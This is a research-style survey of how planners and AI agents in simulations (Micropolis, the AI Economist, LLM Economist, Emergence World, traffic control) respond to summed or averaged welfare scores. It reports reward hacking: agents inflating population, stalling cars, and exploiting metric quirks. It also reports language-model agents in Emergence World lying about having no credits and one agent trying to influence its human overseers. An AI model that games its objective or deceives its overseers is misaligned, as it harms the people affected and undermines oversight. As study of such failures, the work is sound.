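Polyworld, an artificial-life program that Larry Yaeger described in 1994, had a more extreme version of this problem. Its creatures have small neural networks for brains. They move, eat, fight and mate, and they evolve over generations. In one simulation, creatures needed energy to survive, but giving birth used none of the parents' energy. A lineage evolved that Yaeger called "indolent cannibals". Its members hardly moved and lived mainly by mating to produce children, which they could then eat or mate with to produce more.

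If a newborn's body contains 20 units of energy and its parents use none to produce it, each birth creates 20 units of food. Breeding is then an easier way to get food than searching for it. Requiring the parents to give up at least as much energy as the newborn contains would remove this gain. Sugarscape comes closer to this, since both parents have to give up food to have a child.

The Polyworld creatures had no population score and no reason to value a larger population for its own sake. They still crowded their surroundings with newborns because giving birth took little energy. This differs somewhat from the overpopulation described in the theory, because many newborns were soon eaten and the total population may not have been large. A planner scored on total happiness in the same world would have a further reason to encourage births.

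## City simulators optimised for population or for city score

In a city-building game, one player controls the whole society, much like the planner in the economic models and unlike anyone in Sugarscape or Polyworld. Players have spent decades finding out how far they can push the result. Micropolis, the open-source version of SimCity (1989), is the most useful of these games here because it displays both the city's population and a score from 0 to 1,000 for how well the city is doing. A player can try to maximise either number, but the best cities for population have almost nothing in common with the best cities for score.

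### How Micropolis calculates population and score

Hallucinating Splines' *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a 2026 platform on which AI models govern Micropolis cities, gives both formulas. The first is

population = 20 × [residents + 8 × (commercial + industrial)]

where the terms in brackets are the sizes of the city's housing, its shops and offices, and its factories, in the game's own units. A city with 400 units of residents, 30 of commerce and 20 of industry has a population of 20 × (400 + 400), or 16,000. Half of that comes from workplaces, so a player can raise the population by building factories that nobody lives in. The platform's own description of the figure is "not a headcount".

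The score starts from seven problems:

- crime, averaged over the city
- pollution, also averaged
- housing costs, which are 0.7 times the average land value
- taxes, which are ten times the tax rate in per cent
- traffic
- unemployment
- fire

The program adds these up and calculates

score = 4 × (250 − sum/3)

so three extra points on any problem lower the score by four. If the problems add up to 300, the score is 600. The program then makes percentage deductions, for example for buildings without power, for an underfunded police force, and for each type of zone that has reached a limit on its growth. A growing population earns a bonus and a shrinking one a penalty. Finally, the program averages the result with the previous score, so a city that collapses from 900 to 100 first shows 500. A planner judged on the last reading would feel only half of any damage it did just before the end.

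This formula doesn't divide by the number of residents, so the score isn't an average of their happiness. Like an average, though, it doesn't rise just because there are more residents (apart from the bonus for growth), and the crime, pollution and traffic that come with them lower it.

### Agents rewarded for population

In *Using Fractal Neural Networks to Play SimCity 1*, Earle (2019) turned Micropolis into a training environment for reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent saw the whole map and built one thing on one tile. Its reward was the city's current population, plus a bonus for the number of zone types that people occupied. Apart from the bonus, the reward is a total that counts every inhabitant equally, however badly they live.

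Earle gave the agents almost unlimited money and no control over taxes or service budgets. Earle reasoned that a tight budget would mostly have penalised agents early in training, when they build at random. But this also removed the price of building, which is one of the things that can stop a summed score from favouring growth. Most training took place on an empty patch of 16 × 16 tiles.

Early in training, the agents learned to put a single nuclear power plant in a field of connected residential zones, where low-rise housing spread and vanished in patches. They usually repeated this layout for a long time before finding a better one. Earle shortened this phase by letting a person play alongside them. The training program treated the person's moves as the agent's own, so when the person kept placing roads next to houses, which makes taller buildings appear, the agents learned to do the same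 sooner.

In Micropolis, trained agents packed the map with zones for housing, shops and industry, though they tended to avoid industry. They built zones side by side so that power passed from one to the next, and scattered short dead-end roads among the houses. A home needs only a piece of road beside it to support dense development, even if the road leads nowhere, and these roads attracted hardly any traffic. The cities were stable on small maps, but on larger ones the agents couldn't keep the three kinds of zone in balance, and the population swung sharply. One city alternated between being populous and being abandoned.

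The reward didn't penalise those swings themselves. Leaving discounting aside, a city that alternates between 10,000 people and none earns as much as one with a steady 5,000, because the reward counts only the people present, not those who had to leave. The agents were also small networks, each trained within about a day on a single graphics card, so their failure to fill a large map is weak evidence of how a current system would do.

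In *Learning Controllable Content Generators*, Earle, Edwards and colleagues (2021) rewarded the agent for approaching a target residential population rather than for maximising it. The program picked the target at the start of each run, and the reward at each step was how much closer the city had moved to it. With a target of 5,000, growing from 3,000 to 3,500 earns 500 points and growing from 5,000 to 5,500 loses 500, so the agent gains nothing by crowding in more residents than the target. A single agent learned to hit a range of targets, partly by adding or removing roads beside houses to switch them between high and low density.

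When the goal was the highest residential population, the agent built no shops or factories. It packed housing around one power plant, with separate road tiles between the homes. A fixed population target prevents growth beyond a chosen size, but the designer still has to choose that size, and the target doesn't affect how residents live once the city reaches it.

Earle and colleagues also trained agents on a simplified version of the game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, where the target was the guests' happiness. The game does track each guest's mood. To make guests as happy as possible, the agent clustered food and drink stalls by the entrance, because guests buy something whenever they are hungry or thirsty enough, and each purchase gives them a burst of happiness. To make them miserable, it put a few popular but nauseating rides there instead. Because the number of guests was fixed, optimising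 for total or average happiness would have produced the same park.

### Quast's best-scoring and largest cities

In 2026 Jeff Quast, who had played SimCity for 35 years, used Earle's tools to run experiments on both city score and population. He used an algorithm to design cities and published the five with the highest scores and the five with the largest populations. The figures are first-hand, but he published them on his own website without peer review. These are four of the ten cities.

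| City | Population | Score | Crime | Pollution | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 16,560 | 949.5 | 13 | 36 | 1% |
| Among the joint second-best scores | 18,400 | 940 | 22 | 41 | 1% |
| Largest | 709,405 | 467 | 140 | 174 | 2% |
| Fourth largest | 682,590 | 525 | 116 | 168 | 2% |

The largest city has about 43 times the population of the best-scoring one, nearly eleven times the crime level and almost five times the pollution level. Quast's five high-scoring cities each have fewer than 20,000 people, compared with more than 670,000 in each of his five large cities.

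Small cities score better partly because of the limits on growth. A city with more than 500 units of residents needs a stadium, one with more than 100 units of commerce needs an airport, and one with more than 70 units of industry needs a seaport. A city that lacks a building it needs loses part of its score, but airports and seaports pollute so heavily that Quast found it better not to build them. A city that stays within all three limits can have a population of at most 20 × [500 + 8 × (100 + 70)], or 37,200. Much of the advantage of small cities in Micropolis comes from the airport rule rather than from residents disliking big cities.

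Quast also cut spending to the minimum in the best-scoring cities, because raising the tax rate from 1% to 2% lowers the score by almost 30 points. None of the five cities has a fire department, and four have no police station. The program deducts points for an underfunded department but not for a missing one, and it measures the fire problem only by the number of tiles burning at that moment. With its low taxes, the best-scoring city makes a yearly profit of just 6 in the game's currency.

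### If the score were happiness

Suppose each resident of a Micropolis city had a happiness equal to the city's score. Average happiness would be 949.5 in the small city and 467 in the largest, so a planner maximising the average would build the small one. Total happiness, which is the score multiplied by the population, would be about 15.7 million in the small city and 331 million in the largest, 21 times as much.

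The largest city doesn't have the highest total happiness. The fourth largest has 4% fewer people, but its score is 12% higher, so its total is higher, at 358 million. A planner maximising total happiness would choose the fourth largest even though it has 27,000 fewer people, while a planner maximising population, like Earle's agents, would choose the largest.

The comparison also depends on which score counts as zero, as it did for the happiness meter in the theory. The lowest score Micropolis can display is 0, but a designer might reasonably think life at 400 isn't worth living. The table shows the sum, in millions of points, for three choices of zero level.

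| City | Zero at 0 | Zero at 500 | Zero at 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score (16,560 people) | 15.7 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Largest (709,405) | 331.3 | −23.4 | −37.6 |
| Fourth largest (682,590) | 358.4 | 17.1 | 3.4 |

With the zero at 500, the largest city falls to last of the three and the fourth largest ranks first. The small city ranks first only when the zero is above about 514. Raising the zero from 500 to 520 is enough to change the planner's choice from a city of nearly 700,000 people to one of under 17,000.

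The score is one figure for the whole city, so it doesn't measure each resident's happiness. It would be the same for a resident beside a coal plant and one beside a park. The population figure isn't a count of residents either, because workplaces add to it. If Quast's version of the game uses the formula given above, his employment figures imply that only about 6,400 of the small city's 16,560 people come from housing. The factor of 21 therefore illustrates how a sum and an average can give conflicting results for cities that someone has built in the game, but it doesn't measure how much welfare either city contains.

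### Raising the score without improving the city

Several of Quast's methods improve only the measured figures. One uses fountains to lower the crime figure, which is an average over squares of 2 × 2 tiles. The program includes a square only if it contains something built, such as a road or a house, and grass and trees don't count. When a player builds a park, the game draws a fountain one time in five, and the program treats a fountain as something built. A square with a fountain therefore enters the average with little or no crime, because nobody lives there.

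If a hundred squares have an average crime level of 50, adding a hundred fountains with no crime lowers the average to 25, though every resident faces as much crime as before. In Quast's cities, fountains lowered the crime figure by 33 points, which added about 44 points to the score before the percentage deductions. Fountains have this effect because the program averages crime over places; they would not change an average over residents.

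The pollution measure has the opposite flaw. The program divides the map into blocks of 4 × 4 tiles, adds up their pollution, and divides by the number of blocks that have any. If a city has ten blocks at 100, the average is 100. If it then spreads pollution to ten clean blocks, at 10 each, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,100, but the average falls to 55. Cleaning up those ten blocks would raise the average back to 100, and the city would lose 60 points. The arithmetic is the same in Parfit's Hell Three, where the children suffer slightly less than their parents. Quast therefore advises small, high-scoring cities to keep their low levels of pollution on the map. A common strategy instead puts factories at the edge, where some of the pollution drifts off the map.

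The unemployment term is worth more than either of these. It is

unemployment = 255 × [residents / (8 × jobs) − 1]

which is zero when residents and jobs balance. When there are more jobs than residents to fill them, it becomes negative, and the program doesn't stop it at zero as it does the other problems. In the best-scoring city it is −93, which means that residents fill about 64% of the jobs. That is worth 124 points by the basic formula, and Quast puts the bonus at about 128. He describes the term as having no lower bound. Strictly speaking, it can't go below −255, but it gets there only when the last resident has left, and a city on the way gains up to 340 points. (Hallucinating Splines gives a range of 0 to 255 for each problem, so some versions of the game may close this loophole.)

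The formula keeps adding points for a shortage of workers beyond full employment. Such a shortage could help workers by giving them their pick of jobs, but full employment already achieves most of that. An optimiser could earn the extra points by building workplaces or by getting rid of homes.

Some of the strange behaviour hurts the player. Trees and water raise the value of nearby land, but the program stores the credit in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255. If a district and its surroundings are too green, the total passes 255 and starts again from zero, so planting more trees can lower land values and increase crime. Quast found that greenery works best when it covers exactly half of a block. This result comes from the one-byte limit, so a planner that learned it would only appear to have discovered something about parks.

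### Magnasanti

Vincent Ocasla, an architecture student in the Philippines, built Magnasanti, the most famous city designed for population, in SimCity 3000. He spent about four years on it, testing ideas in other cities and working out layouts on graph paper. Magnasanti had 6,005,407 inhabitants, according to The Outline's *You can’t beat an unwinnable game, but you can break it*. The architecture blog mammoth (2010) reports Ocasla's claim that this was the largest stable population the game allows, and therefore a winning solution to a game with no win conditions. He supported the claim with experiments, not a proof, so a larger stable population may be possible.

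Consumerist's *How SimCity Teaches Us The Pinnacle Of Urban Planning* (2010) describes Magnasanti as a city of identical grids in which everyone's workplace is within walking distance. It has subways but no roads. It also has no abandoned buildings, congestion or water pollution, and The Outline adds that it has no crime. The city might score very highly on a measure that left out health and air quality.

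In an interview for Vice's *The Totalitarian Buddhist Who Beat Sim City*, Ocasla listed the city's other problems: suffocating air pollution, high unemployment, no schools, hospitals or fire stations, and a police force that keeps everyone in line. Hardly anyone lives past 50. He ran the city for 50,000 simulated years without it collapsing.

Some of the misery in Ocasla's city may have been necessary to reach a population of six million, but he could apparently have avoided some of it. He told Vice that he could have passed several health ordinances to lengthen residents' lives and chose not to, for what he called practical reasons. Health was not part of his objective. He also meant the city as a work of art about dictators and planners, so he had no reason to soften it.

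A planner scored on population can neglect residents' health, because longer lives don't raise the score if a newcomer replaces everyone who dies. In a city of six million people with an average lifespan of 50 years, about 120,000 die each year. If they lived to 100, half as many would die, but the population would stay the same if births fell to match. The planner therefore has no reason to spend money on hospitals. A score that summed everyone's current happiness would at least fall when people got sick, if the happiness formula included health.

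### A city that improves by having less housing

SimCity took some of its rules from a model that favoured fewer residents. The model, from MIT management professor Jay Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969), simulated the growth and decline of a city. Kevin Baker's *Model Metropolis*, on the history site Bunk, describes how Will Wright used Forrester's theories to turn the static maps of a level editor into the growing cities of SimCity.

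*An Answer From the Computer* (Frazier, 1971) explains that Forrester's city has nine main variables, which change over 250 years. Premium housing ages into housing for workers, which after about 50 years becomes housing for the underemployed, the model's name for people with little or no steady work. Old businesses employ fewer people and old housing holds more, so an ageing city attracts poor people just as it runs out of jobs for them.

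Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"* describes four programmes that Forrester tested on a stagnant city: creating jobs for the underemployed, training them, subsidising welfare and education, and building low-cost housing. Each brought some short-term improvement but then left the city worse off than before. He concluded that the city should demolish slum housing and put new businesses on the land. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) called reducing excess housing essential because the resulting shortage creates a "population-stabilizing pressure" that keeps newcomers from swamping the recovery.

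If cheap housing draws people to a city where they can't find work, building more of it may not help them, while a factory on the same land might. But demolishing housing can also make the city appear to improve just by moving unemployed people out of the area that the model covers. Suppose the city has 100 workers and 80 jobs. If the 20 unemployed workers leave because their homes are demolished, the unemployment rate falls from 20% to zero, even if none of them ever finds work. To tell the two effects apart, we would need to know what happened to the people who moved out.

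Early critics raised versions of this problem. Frazier reports that some objected to the model leaving out the suburbs. Gregory Ingram complained that Forrester never explicitly defined his criteria for judging a programme. John Kain of Harvard thought Forrester exaggerated how strongly available housing attracts newcomers. If Kain was right, new housing would bring in fewer people than the model predicts and do more for existing residents. Frazier thought that critics who called Forrester insensitive to the poor were ignoring the long-term benefits of his proposals.

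Quast noticed that his best-scoring Micropolis cities have fewer homes than their jobs could support. In *The Sumerian Game* (1963), an ancestor of the city-building genre, his best strategy was to systematically starve 3% of the population. He doubts that anyone in 2026 would defend the shortages these models reward. His largest Micropolis cities show that a player who aims for population instead of score can avoid them.

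### Language-model mayors

On Hallucinating Splines, AI models act as mayors of Micropolis cities. They receive the state of a city and send back commands to zone land, build roads or set taxes. One message can contain up to fifty building commands. Hallucinating Splines' *AI Mayors Take Office* shows a running count of 357 mayors, 1,468 cities and 26,452,820 inhabitants, or about 18,000 per city.

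That is close to the size of Quast's best-scoring cities, but it doesn't show that the mayors preferred a good score to a large population. The platform lists top scores on a leaderboard and also classifies cities by size, from village to megalopolis. Its published descriptions don't include which goal each mayor had or how cities with different goals turned out. The average may also include many cities that their mayors soon abandoned, since the platform closes any city that receives no commands for 14 days. It also gives little information about the extremes, since twenty cities of 700,000 people would account for more than half of the total.

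Each map seed on the platform reproduces the same starting terrain, so a researcher could run a proper test by giving one model the same map several times and comparing the cities it builds. One group of runs could ask for the highest score and another for the largest population. A third could ask for the score multiplied by the population. The comparison could show whether a model asked for a high score discovers the use of fountains.

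### What a resident is in these games

Micropolis calculates an approval rating by polling 100 simulated voters, whether the city has 500 people or 700,000. The program draws a random number from 0 to 999 as each voter's expectation, and the voter approves if the city's score is higher. A city with a score of 467 therefore gets about 47% approval. The voters have no address, job or health, so the rating is only a noisy measure of the score. Training a planner on approval would be the same as training it on the score, but with less reliable feedback.

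The residents are quantities that the program stores for each zone and adjusts according to power, roads, land value and demand, so a fall in one doesn't mean that anyone in the game has lost a home. The game's designers chose the score's weights to make the game entertaining and had no need for a theory of welfare. Crime takes about 187 points off the largest city's basic score, so halving its weight could add as many as 93 points. That would probably lift the city from 467 to above 500. If the zero level is 500, the planner would then count the city's 709,405 people as a gain instead of a loss.

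## Learned planners and towns of language-model agents

The residents of Micropolis respond to a planner through fixed formulas. In some newer simulations the inhabitants learn as well, so they may respond to a new tax by working less or finding a way to avoid it, and the planner then has to adjust. These experiments are the closest so far to a trained AI running a society of people who react to it, though nearly all of them leave out births and deaths.

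### How two-level learning works

In two-level learning, a planner and its citizens all learn by reinforcement. On the inner level, each citizen looks for the behaviour that brings it the most reward under the current rules. On the outer level, the planner looks for the rules that give the highest score once the citizens have responded. Suppose the citizens earn 100 coins in total at a tax rate of 20%, but only 30 coins at 50%. A planner that ignored their response would expect the higher rate to raise 50 coins. The higher rate actually raises 15 coins, less than the 20 raised by the lower rate.

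This kind of learning is unstable because each side's problem changes while the other side learns. The planner may abandon a good tax before the citizens have adjusted to it, and citizens who have just adapted to one tax may face another. Researchers usually deal with this by letting the citizens learn faster than the planner or by giving them a head start.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues applied two-level learning to income tax. Four or ten citizens move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Work lowers a citizen's welfare and coins raise it, with diminishing returns. No rule assigns jobs, but the less skilled citizens learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

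Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the program divides the revenue equally among the citizens. Zheng and colleagues first trained the citizens without taxes, then phased in taxes at random rates so that the citizens could cope with many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.

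The planner's main score was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and

equality = 1 − G · N/(N − 1)

where G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one citizen has everything. (This differs from Nash welfare, which multiplies the inhabitants' welfare levels together.) In separate runs, the planner instead maximised an average of the citizens' welfare that gave more weight to the poor.

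For comparison, Zheng and colleagues used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how much people reduce their earnings when taxes rise. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the learned planner arrived at almost the same taxes. On the grid, it beat the formula by these margins:

| Citizens | Equality × productivity | Weighted average welfare |
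|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

The formula does worse on the grid because it assumes that one citizen's choices don't affect another's income. When the tax rate on the second-highest bracket rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, and the gatherers' incomes fell, even though they earned too little to pay that rate.

The citizens also learned to avoid tax. The planner had settled on high rates for middle incomes and lower rates for most incomes above them, which rewards earning a lot in one year and little in the next. As a simplified example, suppose the first 40 coins are untaxed, the next 120 are taxed at 50% and anything more is taxed at 10%. Someone who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays a total of 120 coins. Someone who earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 76. High earners shifted their work between years in this way, but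 not under a schedule modelled on United States federal taxes, where rates rise with income. The learned planner scored higher than that schedule even after losing this revenue.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax policies depends on the chosen welfare score and on the assumption that people can respond only through the actions in the model. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the Saez taxes always scored higher than the American ones on weighted welfare but often scored lower on equality times productivity. Their model also leaves out some possible responses to taxes, such as emigrating or deciding against having a child.

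### A planner that learns from its prompt

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both the planner and 100 workers. Each worker's prompt describes a person with an age, a job and opinions about tax. The workers' skills follow the distribution of incomes in American census data. The workers choose how many hours to work, and the planner adjusts the tax rates once a year.

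After each attempt, the program adds the results to the prompt, along with the best tax schedule so far, and the model proposes the next schedule without being retrained during the run. The planner again did better with longer tax years. It reached about 65% of the best achievable score with tax years of 16 steps and about 90% with 128 steps, because the workers had time to adjust to each schedule.

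The score divides each worker's welfare by their pre-tax income and adds up the results, so a poor worker's welfare counts for more. Compared with actual US tax rates, the planner's tax schedule raised this score by 93% and a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%, although the paper's abstract claims that the planner improved on Saez. Karten and colleagues found the better schedule by trying variations on the planner's own, so the planner had stopped before reaching a better schedule similar to its own. A planner like this might also stop before crowding a town, even if crowding would raise its score.

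In another version, the workers elected the planner. With only three workers, two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less welfare than the other two.

### An allocator tested on people

Simulated citizens may not respond as people would. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) trained a planner on simulated players and then tested it on real people. Nature Communications published a later version, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

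Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner divides some or all of the pool among them, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 or recover from zero. The planner's score is the total that all players keep over 40 rounds. Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate earlier human players, trained the planner on those imitations, and ran 160 games with 640 new participants.

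| Rule for dividing the pool | Games that lasted 40 rounds with all four players active |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% |
| In proportion to what each player last returned | 0% |
| Learned planner | about 36% |

When the pool was divided equally, players could keep everything they received while others refilled it, and it usually ran out. Under the proportional rule, anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. The pool survived in 60% of those games, but always with at least one player shut out. The learned planner also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Players' total takings under the planner were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule and were shared more equally.

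The planner's score was the sum of what the players kept, with no term for equality. If the players return 143 of the 200 units, the pool refills and the sum is 57 in every round, whether four players keep about 14 each or one player keeps all 57. The score itself therefore gave no reason to keep four players in the game, and the planner's tendency to include people must have come from how people behave. One possible reason is that a game with several active players can continue when one of them stops returning anything.

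Averaging over only the players still receiving something would have rewarded the proportional rule for shutting players out. That average is 14 when all four players receive something and 57 when only one does, whereas the average over all four players is about 14 either way.

Koster and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner. It divided the pool proportionally until the pool was nearly full, and equally after that. A retrained planner later earned the players more in total than this rule did, but their earnings were less equal. The players preferred the simple rule and found it fairer and easier to understand, but neither quality was part of the score.

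### What a fixed population hides

The number of people is constant in all three experiments, so a summed score and an averaged one would favour the same policy. The planner can't add people or remove the unhappiest person, so good results in these experiments don't show whether either score is safe for a planner that can.

The population does grow in *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated economy of language-model agents that doesn't use the rules of the game of the same name. Households move in for the first 36 months, until their number reaches a preset maximum, and the number then stays fixed for the next 144 months. The government agent sets taxes and spending but doesn't decide how many households arrive. If it did, it might have a reason to increase the population, since the indicators it tries to improve include total consumption and total output.

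None of these experiments trains a planner under both a sum and an average while giving it control over births or deaths. The formulas they use do allow a rough calculation of what such a planner would gain, however. In the AI Economist, the welfare of a citizen with C coins who has done L units of work is

(C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L

The −1, a convention in economics, sets the welfare of a citizen who has one coin and doesn't work at zero. Suppose a planner could share 1,000 coins among as many idle citizens as it liked. Four citizens would have 250 coins each and a total welfare of about 360. The total is highest, at about 645, with 148 citizens who have fewer than 7 coins each, which is less than the lowest payment for building a house. The average is highest with one citizen. On the real grid, newcomers would also gather, build and block one another's way, so the best population there could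 be quite different.

Equality times productivity mixes the two incentives. Suppose four citizens have 100, 100, 100 and 20 coins. Productivity is 320 and equality is 0.75, so the score is 240. Removing the poorest citizen lowers productivity to 300 but raises equality to 1, so the score goes up to 300. Adding another citizen with 100 coins instead raises the score to 340. A planner with control over the population would therefore have reason to admit the well-off and evict the poor. (With one citizen left, the formula for equality divides by zero.)

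Both tax experiments also give extra weight to the poor, but this protects them only while nobody can come or go. Zheng and colleagues scale their weights to add up to 1, which makes the score a kind of average. If welfare were the number of coins, the poorest of the same four citizens would have five eighths of the weight, and the score would be 50, compared with a plain average of 80. If that citizen left, both would rise to 100. The extra weight therefore raises the gain from evicting the poorest citizen from 20 points to 50.

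Karten and colleagues don't scale their weights, so their score behaves like a sum. If welfare is the square root of income, a worker who earns 100 has a welfare of 10 and adds 10/100, or 0.1. A worker who earns 25 has a welfare of 5 and adds 5/25, or 0.2. A planner that could admit workers would gain twice as much from the poorer one. The same weighting could therefore lead a planner to evict the poor or to fill the town with them, depending on whether the programmer divides by the sum of the weights.

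Researchers could run a direct test in the existing AI Economist simulation. Its planner already acts at the start of each tax year, so they could let it admit or remove one citizen at the same time, then train one copy on total welfare and another on average welfare. They would first have to train the citizens in groups of many sizes, for the same reason that Zheng and colleagues exposed them to random taxes. They would also have to set a penalty for admitting or removing a citizen, and a large enough penalty for either would hide the difference between the two planners again.

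### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the same name, built by the company Emergence AI, in which agents can die. Five towns of ten agents each ran for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each used a different language model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models. Agents can visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, including ones for voting, writing public posts, stealing and arson.

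Agents have to earn energy by taking certain actions, and they die if they run out or if the others vote to remove them. They can also vote to create a new agent. The mixed town approved one and published a welcome letter, but the new agent never appeared. No other town tried to create one.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
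| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 237 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The totals for the three single-model towns (GPT-5-mini, Grok and Gemini) come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The post reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper reports 237.

The GPT-5-mini town had the second-fewest crimes, but all ten of its agents died within seven days because they failed to do what they needed to survive. Fortune (2026) described this as perhaps the most peculiar of the five results. The agents were fairly peaceful while they lived, with one crime per 35 agent-days if all ten survived the full week, and a higher rate if some died sooner. But a crime count can also be low because agents died early, and a town whose agents all died on the first morning could have matched Claude's record of zero.

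Deaths also distort the comparison between Grok and Gemini. Gemini's agents committed nearly four times as many crimes, but they had 15 days, compared with about four days for Grok's agents. The rate was about 4.6 crimes per agent per day in the Gemini town and at least as high in the Grok town.

No AI in Emergence World was optimising a population score. Each agent had goals that went with its role, and Emergence AI states that the environment as a whole had no goal. The GPT-5-mini agents didn't die to keep crime down. But if a planner had lost one point for each crime and nothing else counted, the GPT-5-mini town, where everyone died, would have beaten the Gemini town, where everyone lived, by 681 points. Adding a point for each day each agent lived wouldn't reverse the order, since the Gemini town would earn only 150 points. At nine points a day, the Gemini town would come out ahead. The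 designer would have to decide how many crimes a day of life is worth, which is another way of choosing a zero level.

Other measures have a similar problem when agents die. Akkil and colleagues calculate inequality only among survivors and leave out extinct towns. The three survivors in the mixed town had a Gini coefficient of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for the ten agents in the Claude town. These figures may understate the gap, because an ordinary Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.67 among three agents but can reach 0.9 among ten. The correction for population size that Zheng and colleagues use would raise the coefficients to about 0.89 and 0.53.

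The mixed town lost seven of its ten agents but came first for places explored, variety of tools used and number of public posts. Akkil and colleagues report eleven indicators for this reason and warn against ranking the towns by any one of them. The Claude town, for example, had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and needed a donation, when its account showed otherwise. A planner that judged welfare from what inhabitants said about their needs would have sent resources to these agents.

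### Doubts about language-model societies

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times. They report that the broad outcomes repeated but the exact numbers varied, and the published figures come from one run of each town. They chose cheaper models to keep costs down, and they don't claim that the results rank the models or show what caused the differences. The agents had also read prohibitions on theft and violence in the town's constitution, their own instructions and the tool descriptions, so a low crime count may reflect obedience to a prompt more than how the society developed.

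A language model may also guess what an experiment is for and behave accordingly. Emergence AI reports that some agents showed awareness of the simulation's limits. One agent, Mira, posted messages on billboards to test whether it could influence the humans running the town. Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own removal. An agent that believes it is a character in an experiment might vote that way for the sake of the story, so the vote is poor evidence that its life in the town was going badly.

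The prompt can also supply the result that an experiment reports. One of Karten and colleagues' sample workers is an entrepreneur whose description says that higher taxes feel like a punishment for success. In the experiment, entrepreneurs become dissatisfied when working longer pushes them into a higher tax bracket. Feng and colleagues test their economy against well-known patterns such as the Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation. Their agents reproduce these patterns, but the language models behind them were very probably trained on text about the Phillips curve, so the agents may be repeating what the models learned. Sugarscape's agents can't do this because they only follow a few fixed rules.

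In future tests of population scores, a language model told to maximise total happiness in a town may recognise the repugnant conclusion and limit the population, or it may act the conclusion out because the prompt resembles a philosophy exercise. The town's size would then reflect the model's training text as well as the score. Researchers could check for this by giving the same model the same problem in neutral terms, with "units" in place of people and "output" in place of happiness. If the model fills the grid with units but leaves the town half empty, the wording rather than the score kept the town's population down.

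## Systems that change who is counted or what the meter reads

A planner that can't add or remove anyone can still raise an average by abandoning a few people. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a controlled example, a simulation in which cars from a ramp merge into highway traffic. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. A neural network drives the others, setting each car's acceleration using the positions and speeds of that car and its nearest neighbours.

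The researchers wanted short, smooth journeys, but they rewarded networks of many sizes for average speed. The small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. The larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck on the ramp.

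For example, suppose nine cars drive at 60 km/h while a tenth waits on the ramp at 0. The average speed is 54 km/h. If the tenth car merges and all ten drive at 50, the average falls to 50. Leaving the tenth car on the ramp therefore earns a higher reward, even though that car never arrives. Rewarding total speed would give the same result, since the number of cars is fixed. The waiting car lowers the average by only 6 km/h because speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time has no upper limit. If the road is 5 km long and the car waits an hour before driving off at 60, it takes 65 minutes and the others take 5. The average journey time is then 11 minutes, compared with 6 if the car merges at once and all ten drive at 50.

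In another version, the reward measured only the speed of cars near the merge, and the larger networks again made journeys worse. Pan and colleagues compare this to a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. In the example, a sensor covering only the highway would read 60, and the waiting car would not lower the score.

In both versions, the harm appeared suddenly once the network was large enough, so a designer who tested a small network would have missed it. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted network. In the average-speed version, their three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

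### Users who leave

People can also leave by themselves. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that keep retraining on their current users to minimise the average error. In their model, each group of users changes in size as follows:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

As the service's error rate for a group rises, a smaller share of that group's users stay. Suppose two groups start with 1,000 users each, 100 people join each group every round, and the share who leave equals the error rate. The service gets 10% of group A's requests wrong and 40% of group B's.

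| Round | Group A | Group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 520 | 20.3% |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 250 | 16% |

The average error falls by more than a third, though the service has not improved for anyone. Average satisfaction measured at a single moment would rise for the same reason.

Retraining makes this worse because group B now supplies a fifth of the data instead of half, so the service can reduce its average error by concentrating on group A. If retraining cuts group A's error to 5% and raises group B's to 60%, group A settles at 2,000 users and group B at 167, and the average error falls to about 9%.

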